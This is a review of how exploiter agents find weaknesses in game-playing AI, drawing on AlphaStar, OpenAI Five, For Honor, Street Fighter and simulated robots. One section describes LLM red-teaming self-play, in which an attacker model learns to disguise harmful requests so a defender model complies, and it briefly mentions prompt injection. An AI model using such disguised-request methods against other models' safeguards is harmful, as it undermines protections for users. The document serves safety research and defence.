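| Explorative | 50% | One of the 15% that the main agent follows least accurately | Trained on human games |

The exploiter keeps the same strategy until its next reset. An exploitative exploiter starts with all the main agent's skill and trains on one strong strategy, so it tends to expose errors in how the main agent controls its units. An explorative exploiter learns a strategy that the main agent cannot yet carry out and has probably rarely faced in self-play.

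AlphaStar's bonus for following a build order doesn't work well for unfamiliar strategies, because an agent can earn most of the bonus by building the common items and skipping the key one. Explorative exploiters instead earn reward for each correct item only until their first mistake. Another training signal then pushes them towards the item they missed.

Huang and colleagues tested this on six build orders that the main agent followed badly, including one that leads to Dark Templars. After 400 million steps with AlphaStar's bonus, exploiters never built the last item in any of the six. With the new training, they built it in 50% to 80% of the cases where they had followed the build order correctly up to that point. A strategy that depends on a special building may not win until that building is finished, so an exploiter that always stops short cannot learn that the strategy works.

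### What the goals added

Huang and colleagues trained one league whose exploiters usually received a random one of the 193 strategies as a goal, to separate the effect of having goals from the effect of choosing them well. After five days, its main agent was stronger than one trained with AlphaStar's unconditioned exploiters. The main agent from a league with chosen goals was stronger still.

Each main agent's worst win rate against any main agent from the other leagues in the test appears to have been 6% with unconditioned exploiters, 12% with random goals and 21% with chosen goals. These opponents were not exploiters searching for a weakness, so the true worst win rate could be lower in every league.

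Better exploiters are less useful if the main agent cannot tell which attack is coming. ROA-Star also trains its agents to predict the opponent's strategy from the units and buildings they have seen, and rewards scouting that improves the prediction. On its own, this change appears to have raised the worst win rate to 19%, almost as much as the chosen goals did. With both changes, the worst win rate reached 50%. Against an opponent trained to attack with Stalkers that can teleport short distances, prediction and scouting raised the main agent's win rate from 22% to 52%.

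The ten-day comparison tests the complete system, including prediction and scouting, against the rebuilt AlphaStar on the same hardware:

| Measure | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's worst win rate | 1% | 44% |
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

The opponents for the two win rates came from both leagues. The main agents of ROA-Star and the rebuilt AlphaStar had each trained against a different half of these populations, so neither faced only new opponents. Still, the 1% means that at least one policy beat the rebuilt AlphaStar's main agent almost every time, and ten days of training with unconditioned exploiters had not repaired the weakness that policy used.

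Huang and colleagues measured the variety of the exploiters themselves, using the units and technologies that each one produced against a common opponent. ROA-Star's exploiters scored 0.229, compared with 0.002 for the rebuilt AlphaStar's. The score is the determinant of a table of similarities between exploiters. For two exploiters with similarity $s$, it is

$$1 - s^2,$$

which gives 0.19 when $s = 0.9$ and zero when they are identical. In a larger group, one identical pair is enough to bring the score to zero, however much the rest differ. The gap between the scores therefore doesn't mean that ROA-Star's exploiters had a hundred times as many strategies. A map of the same data does show them covering more ground, including strategies that place buildings near the opponent's base. Like other behavioural measures, it cannot tell us how many weaknesses those strategies used.

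In a harder test after 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professionals, who could watch replays and change their plans between games. It won 12–8 against one and drew 10–10 with the other two. It had led all three at first, so it must have lost most of the later games against the two who drew. The players got better at beating it but found no strategy that worked every time.

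### Rewards before the game ends

An exploiter that learns only from wins and losses gets little guidance while it is losing. In *Minimax Exploiter*, Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024) guide the exploiter with the main agent's evaluations of the game. Several of them work at Ubisoft, which makes the sword-fighting game For Honor, and they wanted league training fast enough for a game whose rules may change daily during development.

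An exploiter in their league trains against a frozen copy of the main agent, so the training program can look up how that copy rates its own position. The exploiter's reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t - \alpha \gamma (1-d) \max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a).$$

Here $R_t$ is the ordinary reward from the game, and $Q(s_{t+1}, a)$ is the main agent's estimate of the reward it will get if it takes action $a$ in the next situation. The factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and discounts later rewards, $d$ is 1 if the game has just ended and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the extra term. The exploiter gets more reward when it reaches situations where the main agent's estimates are low. Bairamian and colleagues also shift the extra term so that it is never positive, because an exploiter could otherwise gain reward by dragging out a duel it was winning.

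In For Honor, a win is worth 10, a loss is worth −10 and $\alpha$ is 0.01. If the main agent rates its position at 6, the exploiter's penalty at that step is about 0.16. If a good attack brings the rating down to −4, the penalty is only about 0.06. The exploiter can therefore learn that the attack was good without waiting for the end of the duel.

The For Honor league used no human games and no league exploiters. An exploiter counted as successful if it won 85% of duels against its target. In 24 hours, the new reward produced 11 successful exploiters in each of three runs. Rewards that added a bonus for landing hits or a penalty for taking them produced nine in their best runs, and a reward based only on winning or losing produced fewer. Over 100 hours, the new reward produced 16 successful exploiters and the win-or-lose reward 13, or one every 6.3 hours instead of every 7.7. Bairamian and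 colleagues describe the method as data-efficient, but they held training time equal and did not count games, so they measured a saving in time.

The main agent from the league with the new reward beat the other leagues' main agents in 66% to 80% of duels. A larger number of successful exploiters does not guarantee a better main agent. The league that penalised exploiters for taking hits produced more exploiters that succeeded than the win-or-lose league did, but its main agent lost 67% of its duels against the win-or-lose league's main agent. The comparison used only the best run from each league, and Bairamian and colleagues did not measure how varied the exploiters were.

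Relying on the main agent's evaluation could also make an exploiter miss some weaknesses. KataGo's evaluation, for example, does not reflect the danger to its ring of stones until the ring is lost. An exploiter with this reward would receive nearly the full penalty at every move while it set up the winning attack. A small $\alpha$ reduces this problem because the final result counts for much more. In Connect Four, an agent that learned only from an opponent's imperfect evaluation ended with an average score of about −0.75. However, an agent that combined the evaluation with the game's result learned faster than one that used the result alone.

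Designers can also reward exploiters for playing in a particular style. In the football league of Song and colleagues, each new exploiter trains only against the newest main agent and takes one to two days to win 80% of its games. Song and colleagues propose rewarding some exploiters for attacking, which tests the main agent's defence, and others for defending, which tests its attack. They did not train a league without these separate rewards, so the effect of the rewards is unknown.

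An earlier stage of the same study shows how such rewards can fail. The game's built-in opponent did not always allow for the offside rule, and agents learned to beat it by sending every player forward. While that opponent remained in the population, agents kept doing this whatever style the rewards favoured. In a run that rewarded some defensive play, the sixteenth agent kept two players back and lost to the built-in opponent, and the seventeenth stopped defending and won. Agents developed varied styles only after the researchers removed that opponent. An exploiter with a bonus for style may likewise ignore the bonus if the main agent has one weakness that is very easy to exploit.

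Some recent leagues have simpler sources of opponents. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes a league for the bluffing card game Coup in which a main exploiter starts from random settings each time the main agent adds a snapshot, then trains for 50,000 games. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes three quarters of its agent's opponents from the agent's past versions and the rest from a fixed pool of 20 policies. A fixed pool can supply unfamiliar styles, but it cannot adapt to weaknesses the agent develops later.

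Game testers need different exploits because they have to report each one. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained a population of attackers against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in the ice hockey game NHL 26. They note that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on a single solution. In one experiment, their method found six ways of scoring, similar to those human testers had found in hours-long sessions. Several of the six may use the same fault in the goalkeeper.

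### Language models and their attackers

A language model trained to refuse harmful requests may still comply if someone disguises the request. Red teaming is the search for prompts that cause such failures. In several recent systems, one model learns to write these prompts while another learns to resist them, much as exploiters and main agents train together in a league.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a given request to get past the defender, the defender answers, and a separate model judges the result. Some requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if the defender refuses one of these, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything.

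Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt. The proof assumes that a refusal earns the defender a reward of zero and a harmful response earns less. Since the defender can always refuse, the game's value to the defender is at least zero. If some prompt drew a harmful response, the attacker could send that prompt every time and keep the defender's reward below that value, which is impossible at equilibrium. As with PSRO, the guarantee depends on reaching the equilibrium, which they acknowledge is difficult in practice. It also covers only responses that the judging model classifies as harmful.

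Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. That attacker came to repeat a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when given very different requests. Training with Self-RedTeam reduced the success rate of attacks on existing models by up to 95% across 14 tests.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that attackers can become less varied even when the defender keeps learning. Tava trained separate attacker and defender models for 12 rounds, with two updates to the attacker and one to the defender in each. The attacker's only reward was for success. After each update, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and an encoder turned each attack into a point in space so that similar texts lay close together. If $D_b$ is the average distance between the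 attacks for request $b$, the measure of remaining variety is

$$\frac{\sum_b D_b(\text{trained attacker})}{\sum_b D_b(\text{untrained attacker})}.$$

The three runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, so the attackers had lost more than a third of their initial variety. Their first attempts, however, succeeded against the original defender 58 to 81 percentage points more often than the untrained attacker's. In two of the runs, variety rose to 1.41 and 1.66 before falling, so a shorter experiment could have suggested that training increased variety.

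The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because they use different baselines. Liu and colleagues compared two trained attackers, whereas Tava compared each attacker with itself before training. For example, an attacker that kept 59% of its variety would be about 18% more varied than one that kept 50%, although both had become less varied. The studies also used different models, rewards and measures. Tava had no run with a fixed defender, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learning defender slows the loss of variety or contributes to it.

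*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) sets out several possible reasons why attackers come to use a narrower range of attacks, and what to expect if each is correct. If attackers narrow because the defender adapts to them, they should narrow less when the defender stays fixed. Some attacks may also work better from the start, and training then makes the attacker use them more often. In that case the attacker would resemble the football agents, which kept to one easy way of winning.

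These systems share other features with leagues. *MAGIC* (2026) first trains its attacker on a collection of known attacks, because an untrained model attacks poorly, much as AlphaStar's exploiters start by learning from human games. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that attackers trained against a relatively strong defender produced attacks that worked better on models they had not trained against. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), the defender resisted the attacker it had trained with relatively well, but the same attacker succeeded on about 56% of requests against another model. As with AlphaStar's main agents, a defender's resistance to the attackers it trained with is weak evidence that it will resist new ones.

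Unlike a league, Self-RedTeam has only one current attacker, as did each of Tava's runs. Neither system stores frozen attackers for the defender to meet again, or gives it more practice against those that still succeed. A defender could therefore lose its resistance to an early attack that the current attacker no longer tries. Neither system resets the attacker to make it look for a different approach. The attacker's task is also narrower than an exploiter's, since it is given a harmful request to disguise and does not have to decide what kind of harm to look for. Liu and colleagues mention a separate project that used a population to train against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

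### What the comparisons leave open

The game studies all found that exploiters do better when they are given more than a starting policy trained on human play and a reward for winning. Main agents became stronger when exploiters continued an earlier attack, followed a set strategy or received rewards during the game, in the leagues that tested each change. The declining success of AlphaStar's exploiters is therefore poor evidence that its main agents had no weaknesses left.

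How much the same changes would have helped the original AlphaStar is less clear, because the leagues gave their exploiters very different amounts of training and used different baselines:

| League | Longest exploiter attempt before a reset or new start | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 4 billion steps for a main exploiter | Leagues without some or all exploiters |
| TStarBot-X | About 150 million steps, but an attempt can continue an earlier one | A small copy of AlphaStar's league |
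| ROA-Star | 400 million steps for a main exploiter | A small copy of AlphaStar's league |
| For Honor | Until it wins 85% of duels | Exploiters with other rewards |
| Football | Until it wins 80% of games, usually one to two days | No league without exploiters |

In ROA-Star's copy of AlphaStar, each main exploiter trained for a tenth of the original number of steps. Exploiters that fail under that limit might succeed with ten times as many steps, and giving them goals might then help less. The two Tencent studies also each covered one race on one map, so there were fewer strategies to find than with AlphaStar's three races.

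Much of the added variety came from people. TStarBot-X's special starting policies and ROA-Star's 193 strategies came from human games, and designers chose what the football exploiters should practise. This efficiently covers weaknesses that people already know how to attack, but it is less likely to reveal an exploit that no human plays. None of these game studies checked for such an exploit by freezing the finished main agent and training a new exploiter against it.

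## OpenAI Five's training, and what human players found in both systems

Human players, like exploiter networks, can study a finished agent for weaknesses. Thousands of people tried to beat the final version of OpenAI Five, which had trained without exploiters. If self-play alone leaves many easily exploited weaknesses, these players should have found some. People also played against AlphaStar, but they played fewer games and did not know they were facing it.

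### Self-play against past versions

Berner and colleagues describe no exploiter agents in OpenAI Five's training. The current policy learned nothing from human games. It played 80% of its games against itself and 20% against its past versions. The researchers included past versions to prevent what they call strategy collapse, in which the agent forgets how to beat older strategies.

Each past version $i$ had a quality score $q_i$. When the current agent needed a past opponent, it met version $i$ with probability

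$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}.$$

If the past version won the game, its score stayed the same. If the current agent won, the score fell:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{0.01}{N p_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of past versions. Every ten iterations of training, a copy of the current agent joined the pool with a score equal to the highest one there.

Dividing by $p_i$ makes up for the fact that some versions play more often than others. If the agent beats version $i$ in a share $w_i$ of their games, then the average fall in that version's score, per game against any past version, is

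$$p_i \cdot w_i \cdot \frac{0.01}{N p_i} = \frac{0.01\, w_i}{N}.$$

The probability $p_i$ cancels, so how fast a version's score falls depends only on how often the agent beats it. Suppose two versions start with equal scores, and the agent beats one in 90% of games and the other in 50%. After 500 games per version in the pool, their scores have fallen by about 4.5 and 2.5. The agent is then about seven times ($e^2$) as likely to meet the version it finds harder.

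This rule guards against forgetting much as AlphaStar's PFSP does. If the agent can no longer beat an old version, that version's score stops falling while the others keep falling, so the agent gradually plays it more often. The correction is slower than in PFSP because a score never rises, even when an old opponent starts winning again.

But every opponent is a version of the agent from some stage of training, so the agent never meets a strategy that no version has used, whatever the scores. Self-play can still discover new strategies, since the current policy earns more reward when it finds a way to beat its own habits. But the policy changes in small steps from how it already plays, and both sides use the same policy. AlphaStar's main exploiters, which reset to human play, were not tied to the main agents' habits in this way.

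Self-play can make an agent weaker against other opponents. In a later training run, agents began to buy an item called Divine Rapier, and their results against a fixed set of reference opponents got worse. When Berner and colleagues repeated the experiment with the item banned, the agents kept improving.

### Randomised training games

OpenAI varied the conditions of the game as well as the opponents. In each training game, both teams received random heroes from the pool of 17. The heroes' starting gold, health regeneration, speed, armour and other properties varied slightly. Fixed scripts chose the heroes' items, but in training OpenAI randomly swapped, added or removed some items so that the agent would meet opponents with unfamiliar equipment.

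Some of the randomisation helped the agent discover useful actions without copying humans. One example involved Roshan, a powerful creature that neither team controls. Early in training, the heroes lost every fight with Roshan, so the agent would have learned to avoid it, even after becoming strong enough to win. OpenAI therefore set Roshan's health at random between zero and its normal value, so that some early attacks succeeded and the agent could learn that attacking was worthwhile.

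OpenAI also assigned each hero to some of the three main paths across the map and penalised it for leaving them, because the agents had been moving as a group of five, which won fights but gave up resources elsewhere. When Berner and colleagues later trained agents with and without the assignments, they found little benefit from them.

Some evidence suggests that randomisation made OpenAI's earlier Dota bots harder to beat. The announcement of OpenAI Five (OpenAI, 2018) describes the company's first Dota agent, from March 2017, which could beat scripted programs but became confused against people. The agent started to beat people after OpenAI randomised the units' properties. Later, a test player was consistently beating OpenAI's bot for one-against-one games, but began to lose after OpenAI increased the randomisation. The announcement does not compare this with an equal amount of extra training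 without the change, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training itself.

Randomisation prepares the agent for variations that the designers thought of, and for whatever else those variations happen to cause. Unlike an exploiter, it does not target the agent's weaknesses.

### Exploits of the one-against-one bot

The one-against-one bot played a much simpler game than OpenAI Five, with one hero on each side. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes the bot's matches that August at The International, the game's world championship. The bot trained with a few dozen approved lists of items. On the Monday, it won two of three games against the professional player Pajkatt. Pajkatt won the other by buying a magic wand early. The wand gains charges when an opponent casts abilities in its owner's sight, and the owner can spend those charges on healing.

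Pajkatt drew the bot into a fight and then used the wand and other items to recover. The bot was usually good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never met an opponent who got a wand early. OpenAI added his choice of items to the approved lists and continued training. By Thursday, the bot had learned to cast its attacks from where the opponent could not see it, which stops a wand from gaining charges, a rule the developers had not known about. The bot may have learned this to counter the wand, although OpenAI does not make the connection.

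Self-play produced an exploit of its own and fixed it in the same week. That Wednesday, the newest version kept losing health at the start of the game. OpenAI found that it was baiting its opponent, a copy of itself, into attacking too aggressively. With further self-play, the bot learned to counter the bait. Meanwhile, the developers used Monday's version for the opening and the new version for the rest of the game.

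The bot then beat Sumail, the top one-against-one player, in six games out of six, and he called it unbeatable. But OpenAI also let people at the championship play the bot and encouraged them to win by any means. In more than 1,000 games, they found three kinds of exploit:

| Exploit | What the player did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Creep pulling | Attacked the bot's creeps (computer-controlled soldiers) as they appeared, so that dozens of them chased the player around the map | The bot's tower eventually fell |
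| Early speed advantage | Bought two cheap items, Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, to move faster than the bot | An early kill, after which one more was enough to win |
| Level 1 kill | Hit the bot with three to five area attacks in quick succession at the start | The bot died before it could gain a level |

The exploits are different. Creep pulling barely involves fighting the bot, and a defence against it would not stop a fast opponent or a burst of accurate attacks. The speed exploit is closer to Pajkatt's, since both relied on items whose effects the bot had not learned to handle. If we count those two as one weakness, people had found four exploits of three weaknesses. The nine ring attacks on KataGo all used one weakness.

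People may find more varied exploits because they know the rules and can reason about them. A player can guess that the bot has never seen its soldiers led away, then test the idea in one game. A learning agent would have to lead them away by accident, do it for long enough to bring down the tower, and repeat this many times. Not every idea worked; one player tried and failed to distract the bot with couriers, the units that deliver items.

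The level 1 kill took great skill, but several players who managed it had lower ratings than the professionals the bot had beaten. Irpan notes on his blog that the public played an older version of the bot, which may have been easier to beat. Members of the public also played far more games in total than any professional and were not trying to play normally. Six games against one expert were a poor guide to how the bot would do against a crowd looking for tricks.

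OpenAI believed it could fix all three faults the same way as Pajkatt's, by training the bot against them. It added that this would not be enough for the full game, where the agent would have to handle strange situations it had never seen. The fix also depended on people finding the exploit first, which is the exploiters' job in a league.

### OpenAI Five against professional teams

OpenAI Five met strong human teams at several stages of its training. These are the main results that Berner and colleagues list from August 2018 onwards:

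| Date | Opponent | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
| August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0 | 1 |
| August 2018 | Chinese professionals | 0 | 1 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| April 2019 | OG | 2 | 0 |

The first loss in the table is a special case because the audience deliberately chose a bad combination of heroes for OpenAI Five. OpenAI (2018) reports that the network's estimate of its chance of winning was 2.9% before play began. The estimates for the previous two games, in which it had selected its own heroes, were 95% and 76%.

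An opponent could not normally force such a combination on OpenAI Five. To choose heroes, OpenAI had the network estimate the result for each of 11 million possible pairings of teams, then searched for the best selection. The search looked for strong replies to the system's own choices, but it covered only this small part of the game and depended on the accuracy of the network's estimates.

The other losses that August suggest a weakness in long games. All five games OpenAI Five lost lasted more than 35 minutes, and the three it won ended within 25. Berner and colleagues write that early versions preferred large group fights to gathering resources for later. This brought quick wins when the fights went well, but opponents who avoided the fights could get far ahead, and the agent had no way to recover. OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results* (2018) attributes a loss at the championship to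 strategic attacks by the human team.

By October, OpenAI Five could also win long games, including two against Team Lithium that took more than 48 minutes. Berner and colleagues report that later versions gathered resources when they were behind and concentrated them on their strongest heroes, as human teams do. The agent had thus largely corrected a broad strategic fault without training against an exploiter. OpenAI (2019) attributes the improvement since August mainly to eight times as much training computation. It reports that the April version beat the August version in 99.9% of games, though they played under newer rules that favoured the April version.

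WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG, the reigning world champions, picked heroes to exploit the bots' supposed trouble with early ambushes and unpredictable play. OG lost both games. Afterwards, an interviewer asked the OG player N0tail whether his team could win one game out of five. As Irpan quotes him, he was sure they could, and he believed that with 50 games they would start winning "very very reliably". He thought the bots had exploitable flaws in how they handled the parts of the map each side could see.

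### The Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against the agent that had played OG, in an event called the Arena. OpenAI had announced the event as a test of how far people could exploit OpenAI Five or reliably beat it. During the event, nadipity, a member of the OpenAI team, wrote on Reddit that, according to a colleague, the agent was frozen and would not learn from the games. Anyone who found an exploit could therefore keep using it.

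OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Berner and colleagues counted a game as a win if the human team abandoned it, which happened 3,140 times. Some teams left right after hero selection, before the main game had started. Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five, winning 42 of the 4,117 games that people finished, or about 1%.

The 1% human win rate in completed games may overestimate how often the same teams would have won if they had finished every game. People tended to leave when they were losing, so the completed games probably include too large a share of good human performances. The 0.6% rate for all games could be too low, since humans might have won a few of the games they abandoned.

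The wins were unevenly spread. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first came only after 459 games, and that one team won ten times. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* describes winning streaks of three to ten games. If one team won ten of the 42 games, the other 28 successful teams shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once.

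Luck cannot explain ten wins in a row. A team with a 1% chance of winning each game would win ten straight once in $10^{20}$ attempts, and a team with a 50% chance would do so only about once in 1,000. The players must have been much better than the rest or have found a strategy that worked nearly every time. Neither GamesBeat nor WIN.gg describes how they played, though WIN.gg reports that teams generally repeated whatever had worked for them. If this team did the same, it had found an exploit, and OpenAI Five was far less robust than its overall record suggests.

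Any such exploit was probably hard to carry out. GamesBeat quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, as saying that the Dota community had worked together to catalogue the agent's weaknesses. Brockman concluded that nobody had found the easy exploits that usually defeat hand-written game programs. If there had been a simple trick, other teams could have copied it and losses would have climbed quickly, unless the trick was discovered late or the team that found it kept it secret. The players who beat OpenAI Five were also very good, with an average rating of 6,500, while OpenAI's figures from 2017 put 58% of players below 3,000.

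Players noticed faults that seldom made OpenAI Five lose. It sometimes placed four wards, which reveal part of the map, on the same spot. In the Reddit discussion, one team member guessed it was emptying its item slots to make room for something better, and another said it used wards worse than the team had expected. Another fault came from training only against itself. OpenAI Five had learned to expect opponents who could defend against five attacking heroes as well as it could, so it greatly underestimated how well such attacks would work against people.

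The network also lacked some information that human players could see. A participant in the discussion pointed out that it had no input showing where a spell called Shrapnel was falling. The heroes walked into the area and left only after they began to lose health. A member of the team agreed that some observations were missing. Training against an exploiter could not have fully fixed this fault, because even if the exploiter punished the heroes for walking into Shrapnel, the network had no way to locate the area they needed to avoid.

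### A stronger agent from the same method

After the Arena, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch. OpenAI Five had trained through ten months of changes to its network and the game, while Rerun used the final settings from the start. Rerun needed about a fifth of OpenAI Five's computation and eventually won more than 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues stopped training it at that point, although it was still improving.

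Rerun's win rate implies that OpenAI Five's exploitability was about 0.96 or more, provided the two agents played each side equally often. Human teams had won only about 1% of the games they finished, but that was very weak evidence of how exploitable OpenAI Five was, since Rerun could beat it almost every time.

Rerun probably won because it was better at most parts of the game, rather than because it had discovered a particular weakness in OpenAI Five. It learned by playing itself and was not trained to beat OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues do not report whether Rerun would have lost to the team that won ten games in the Arena. As with AlphaStar's main agents, games between Rerun and OpenAI Five might not reveal a weakness that they shared.

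### AlphaStar's anonymous games

Vinyals and colleagues tested three versions of AlphaStar for each race on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online service. The version trained only on human games played 30 games per race, and a version from day 27 of league training played 60. The final version, from day 44, started at the day-27 version's rating and played another 30 games per race. It reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, which placed it above 99.8% of ranked players.

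AlphaStar played these games anonymously, so opponents who did not know they were playing a program had no reason to look for a program's weaknesses. Even those who guessed would have had little chance to test an idea, improve it and try again. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not directly measure how AlphaStar would fare against such repeated attempts.

So few games could easily have missed a serious weakness. Suppose one opponent in 100 happened to play in a way that always beat the Terran agent. The chance of meeting at least one such opponent in 30 games is

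$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26.$$

About three times in four, the test would not reveal the weakness. If it did, the result would be a single loss, which would look like any other and barely affect the rating. But an opponent who knew about the weakness could win every game.

An earlier prototype of AlphaStar lost a live match to the professional player MaNa in January 2019. OpenAI noted a few months later that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had both beaten good professionals in private and then lost to professionals in public. One loss cannot show whether the winner had found an exploit or just played better that day. The 20-game matches against ROA-Star tested this more directly, because professionals could adapt between games.

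### What games against the public can show

A successful exploit is strong evidence of a weakness because other people can repeat it. If one person leads the bot's soldiers around the map and brings down its tower, that is enough to show the weakness exists, without thousands of games. A long run of failures is harder to interpret because it depends on who was playing and what they tried.

The Arena was a much better search for exploits than AlphaStar's online games. Its players knew they faced a program, could share what they learned, and played the same frozen agent each time. But the event lasted four days, and the average team played only 2.3 games, far fewer than the 50 that N0tail wanted. Many teams may just have wanted to play a famous opponent. A high win rate against such teams mostly reflects strength, so the one team that kept winning is better evidence about exploitability than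 the thousands that lost.

People are also limited in what they can carry out. OpenAI Five reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than a typical person, and its five heroes coordinated their attacks very closely. Some plans might beat it only if five players matched that speed and coordination, so a human team would fail even with the right idea. A trained opponent could carry out such a plan but might never discover it. Human players and trained opponents can therefore find different weaknesses, and an agent that beats one may still lose to the other.

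These results also don't show whether AlphaStar's exploiters made it more robust than OpenAI Five. The systems played different games, and limiting OpenAI Five to 17 heroes removed many strategies that people might have used against it. AlphaStar also never faced a public search for weaknesses like the Arena. To measure what exploiters add, researchers would have to train agents for the same game with and without exploiters, then let equally skilled people play both for long enough to learn the agents' habits.

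## Exploiters trained against finished agents

Researchers can freeze a finished agent and train a new exploiter to beat it, which lets them search for weaknesses more thoroughly than the public can. The exploiter can play millions of games, and its target is fixed, unlike the targets of AlphaStar's main exploiters. The frozen agent has never played against this exploiter, so it can't have learned a specific counter to it.

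As in PSRO, a fixed opponent makes this an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Suppose the exploiter takes action $a$ in situation $s$, while the frozen agent chooses its action $v$ using its policy $\pi$. The next situation $s'$ then follows from the rules of the game, $T$:

$$v \sim \pi(s), \qquad s' \sim T(s, a, v).$$

The agent's policy $\pi$ is fixed, so the exploiter can treat the agent as part of the game's rules. If the exploiter wins a share $w$ of its games and none are draws, the agent's exploitability is at least $2w - 1$.

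An exploiter can have a high win rate without having found a particular weakness, because it may simply play better, as Rerun probably did against OpenAI Five. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a cycle in which the exploiter beats the agent, the agent beats some third player, and the third player beats the exploiter. How much training the attack needs also matters, since one way to beat an agent is to train a copy of it for longer.

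### Street Fighter agents with and without a league

*FightLadder*, the fighting-game benchmark, comes closest to testing what a league's exploiters add. It trained agents for Street Fighter II with five two-player methods, then froze the highest-rated agents from each and trained new exploiters against them, using the same learning algorithm for every exploiter. Both players controlled the same character and saw only the screen. Separate agents learned to play on the left and on the right.

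All five methods began with a policy trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent, and the researchers tested that policy too. In independent learning, which is close to plain self-play, two agents train against each other's current version. In a two-speed variant, one of them learns much more slowly. The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side.

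| Training method | Steps in millions (left / right) | Best Elo (left / right) | Fresh exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | Not given | Not given | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-speed learning | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
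| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

Left and right refer to the frozen agent's side. The exploiters beat every method's agents in at least 88% of games, so none of the agents was close to an equilibrium policy.

The league produced much stronger agents, but they were hardly any harder to exploit. Based on Elo ratings, its best left-side agent should beat the best right-side agent from fictitious self-play in about 96% of games. Averaged over both sides, newly trained exploiters won 94% of games against the league's agents and 93.5% against agents from independent learning, which had trained about a fourteenth as much. The results varied by up to five percentage points between runs, so the small differences among most of the methods mean little.

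The researchers conclude that league training and PSRO can make agents more robust than training against the built-in opponent alone. The figures support this, but the improvement is small, and independent learning did about as well.

Results within the league gave little sign of this problem. At one stage of training, the current left-side main agent beat every right-side agent in the league except the current main agent. The right-side main exploiter was also working as intended, beating all the earlier left-side main agents. Judging from these games, the left-side main agent had learned to deal with the exploits its league had found, but the fresh exploiters' success suggests that many other exploits remained.

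Some of the remaining weaknesses were simple. Human players could beat the trained agents fairly consistently by staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moments.

This is the best direct evidence that a league with exploiters can leave its main agents highly exploitable, but it is weaker evidence about AlphaStar. The whole league trained for fewer steps than a single AlphaStar main exploiter could take in one attempt, although a step is not the same amount of play in the two games. The league also had no human games to learn from. The built-in opponent had an Elo rating of 1541 when playing on the right, slightly above the league's best right-side agent, so the fresh exploiters may have won partly because they were better players overall. A league that trained stronger agents for longer might have left fewer weaknesses.

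The test is also unfavourable to PSRO. PSRO's guarantee covers its final mixture of policies, but the researchers tested only the highest-rated policy on each side, which could be easy to exploit even if the mixture were not.

### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed, in contests between simulated robots, that an exploiter can beat a strong agent without playing well. Another team had trained the agents by self-play against random past versions for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. The exploiters trained against the frozen agents for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. They could see how the agents acted but had no access to the agents' networks.

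In one contest, a runner tries to cross a line while a blocker tries to stop it. A normally trained blocker won 47% of games against the runner, while an exploiter playing the blocker won 86%. The exploiter stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over or failed to reach the line.

To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues hid the exploiter's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then won 99% of its games against the exploiter. Hiding the normal blocker's position instead raised that blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%. The exploiter therefore won by affecting what the runner saw, while putting almost no physical obstacle in its way.

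Opponents that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of games in this contest, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the runner's failure. Only certain strange positions caused it, and the exploiter had to find them by training.

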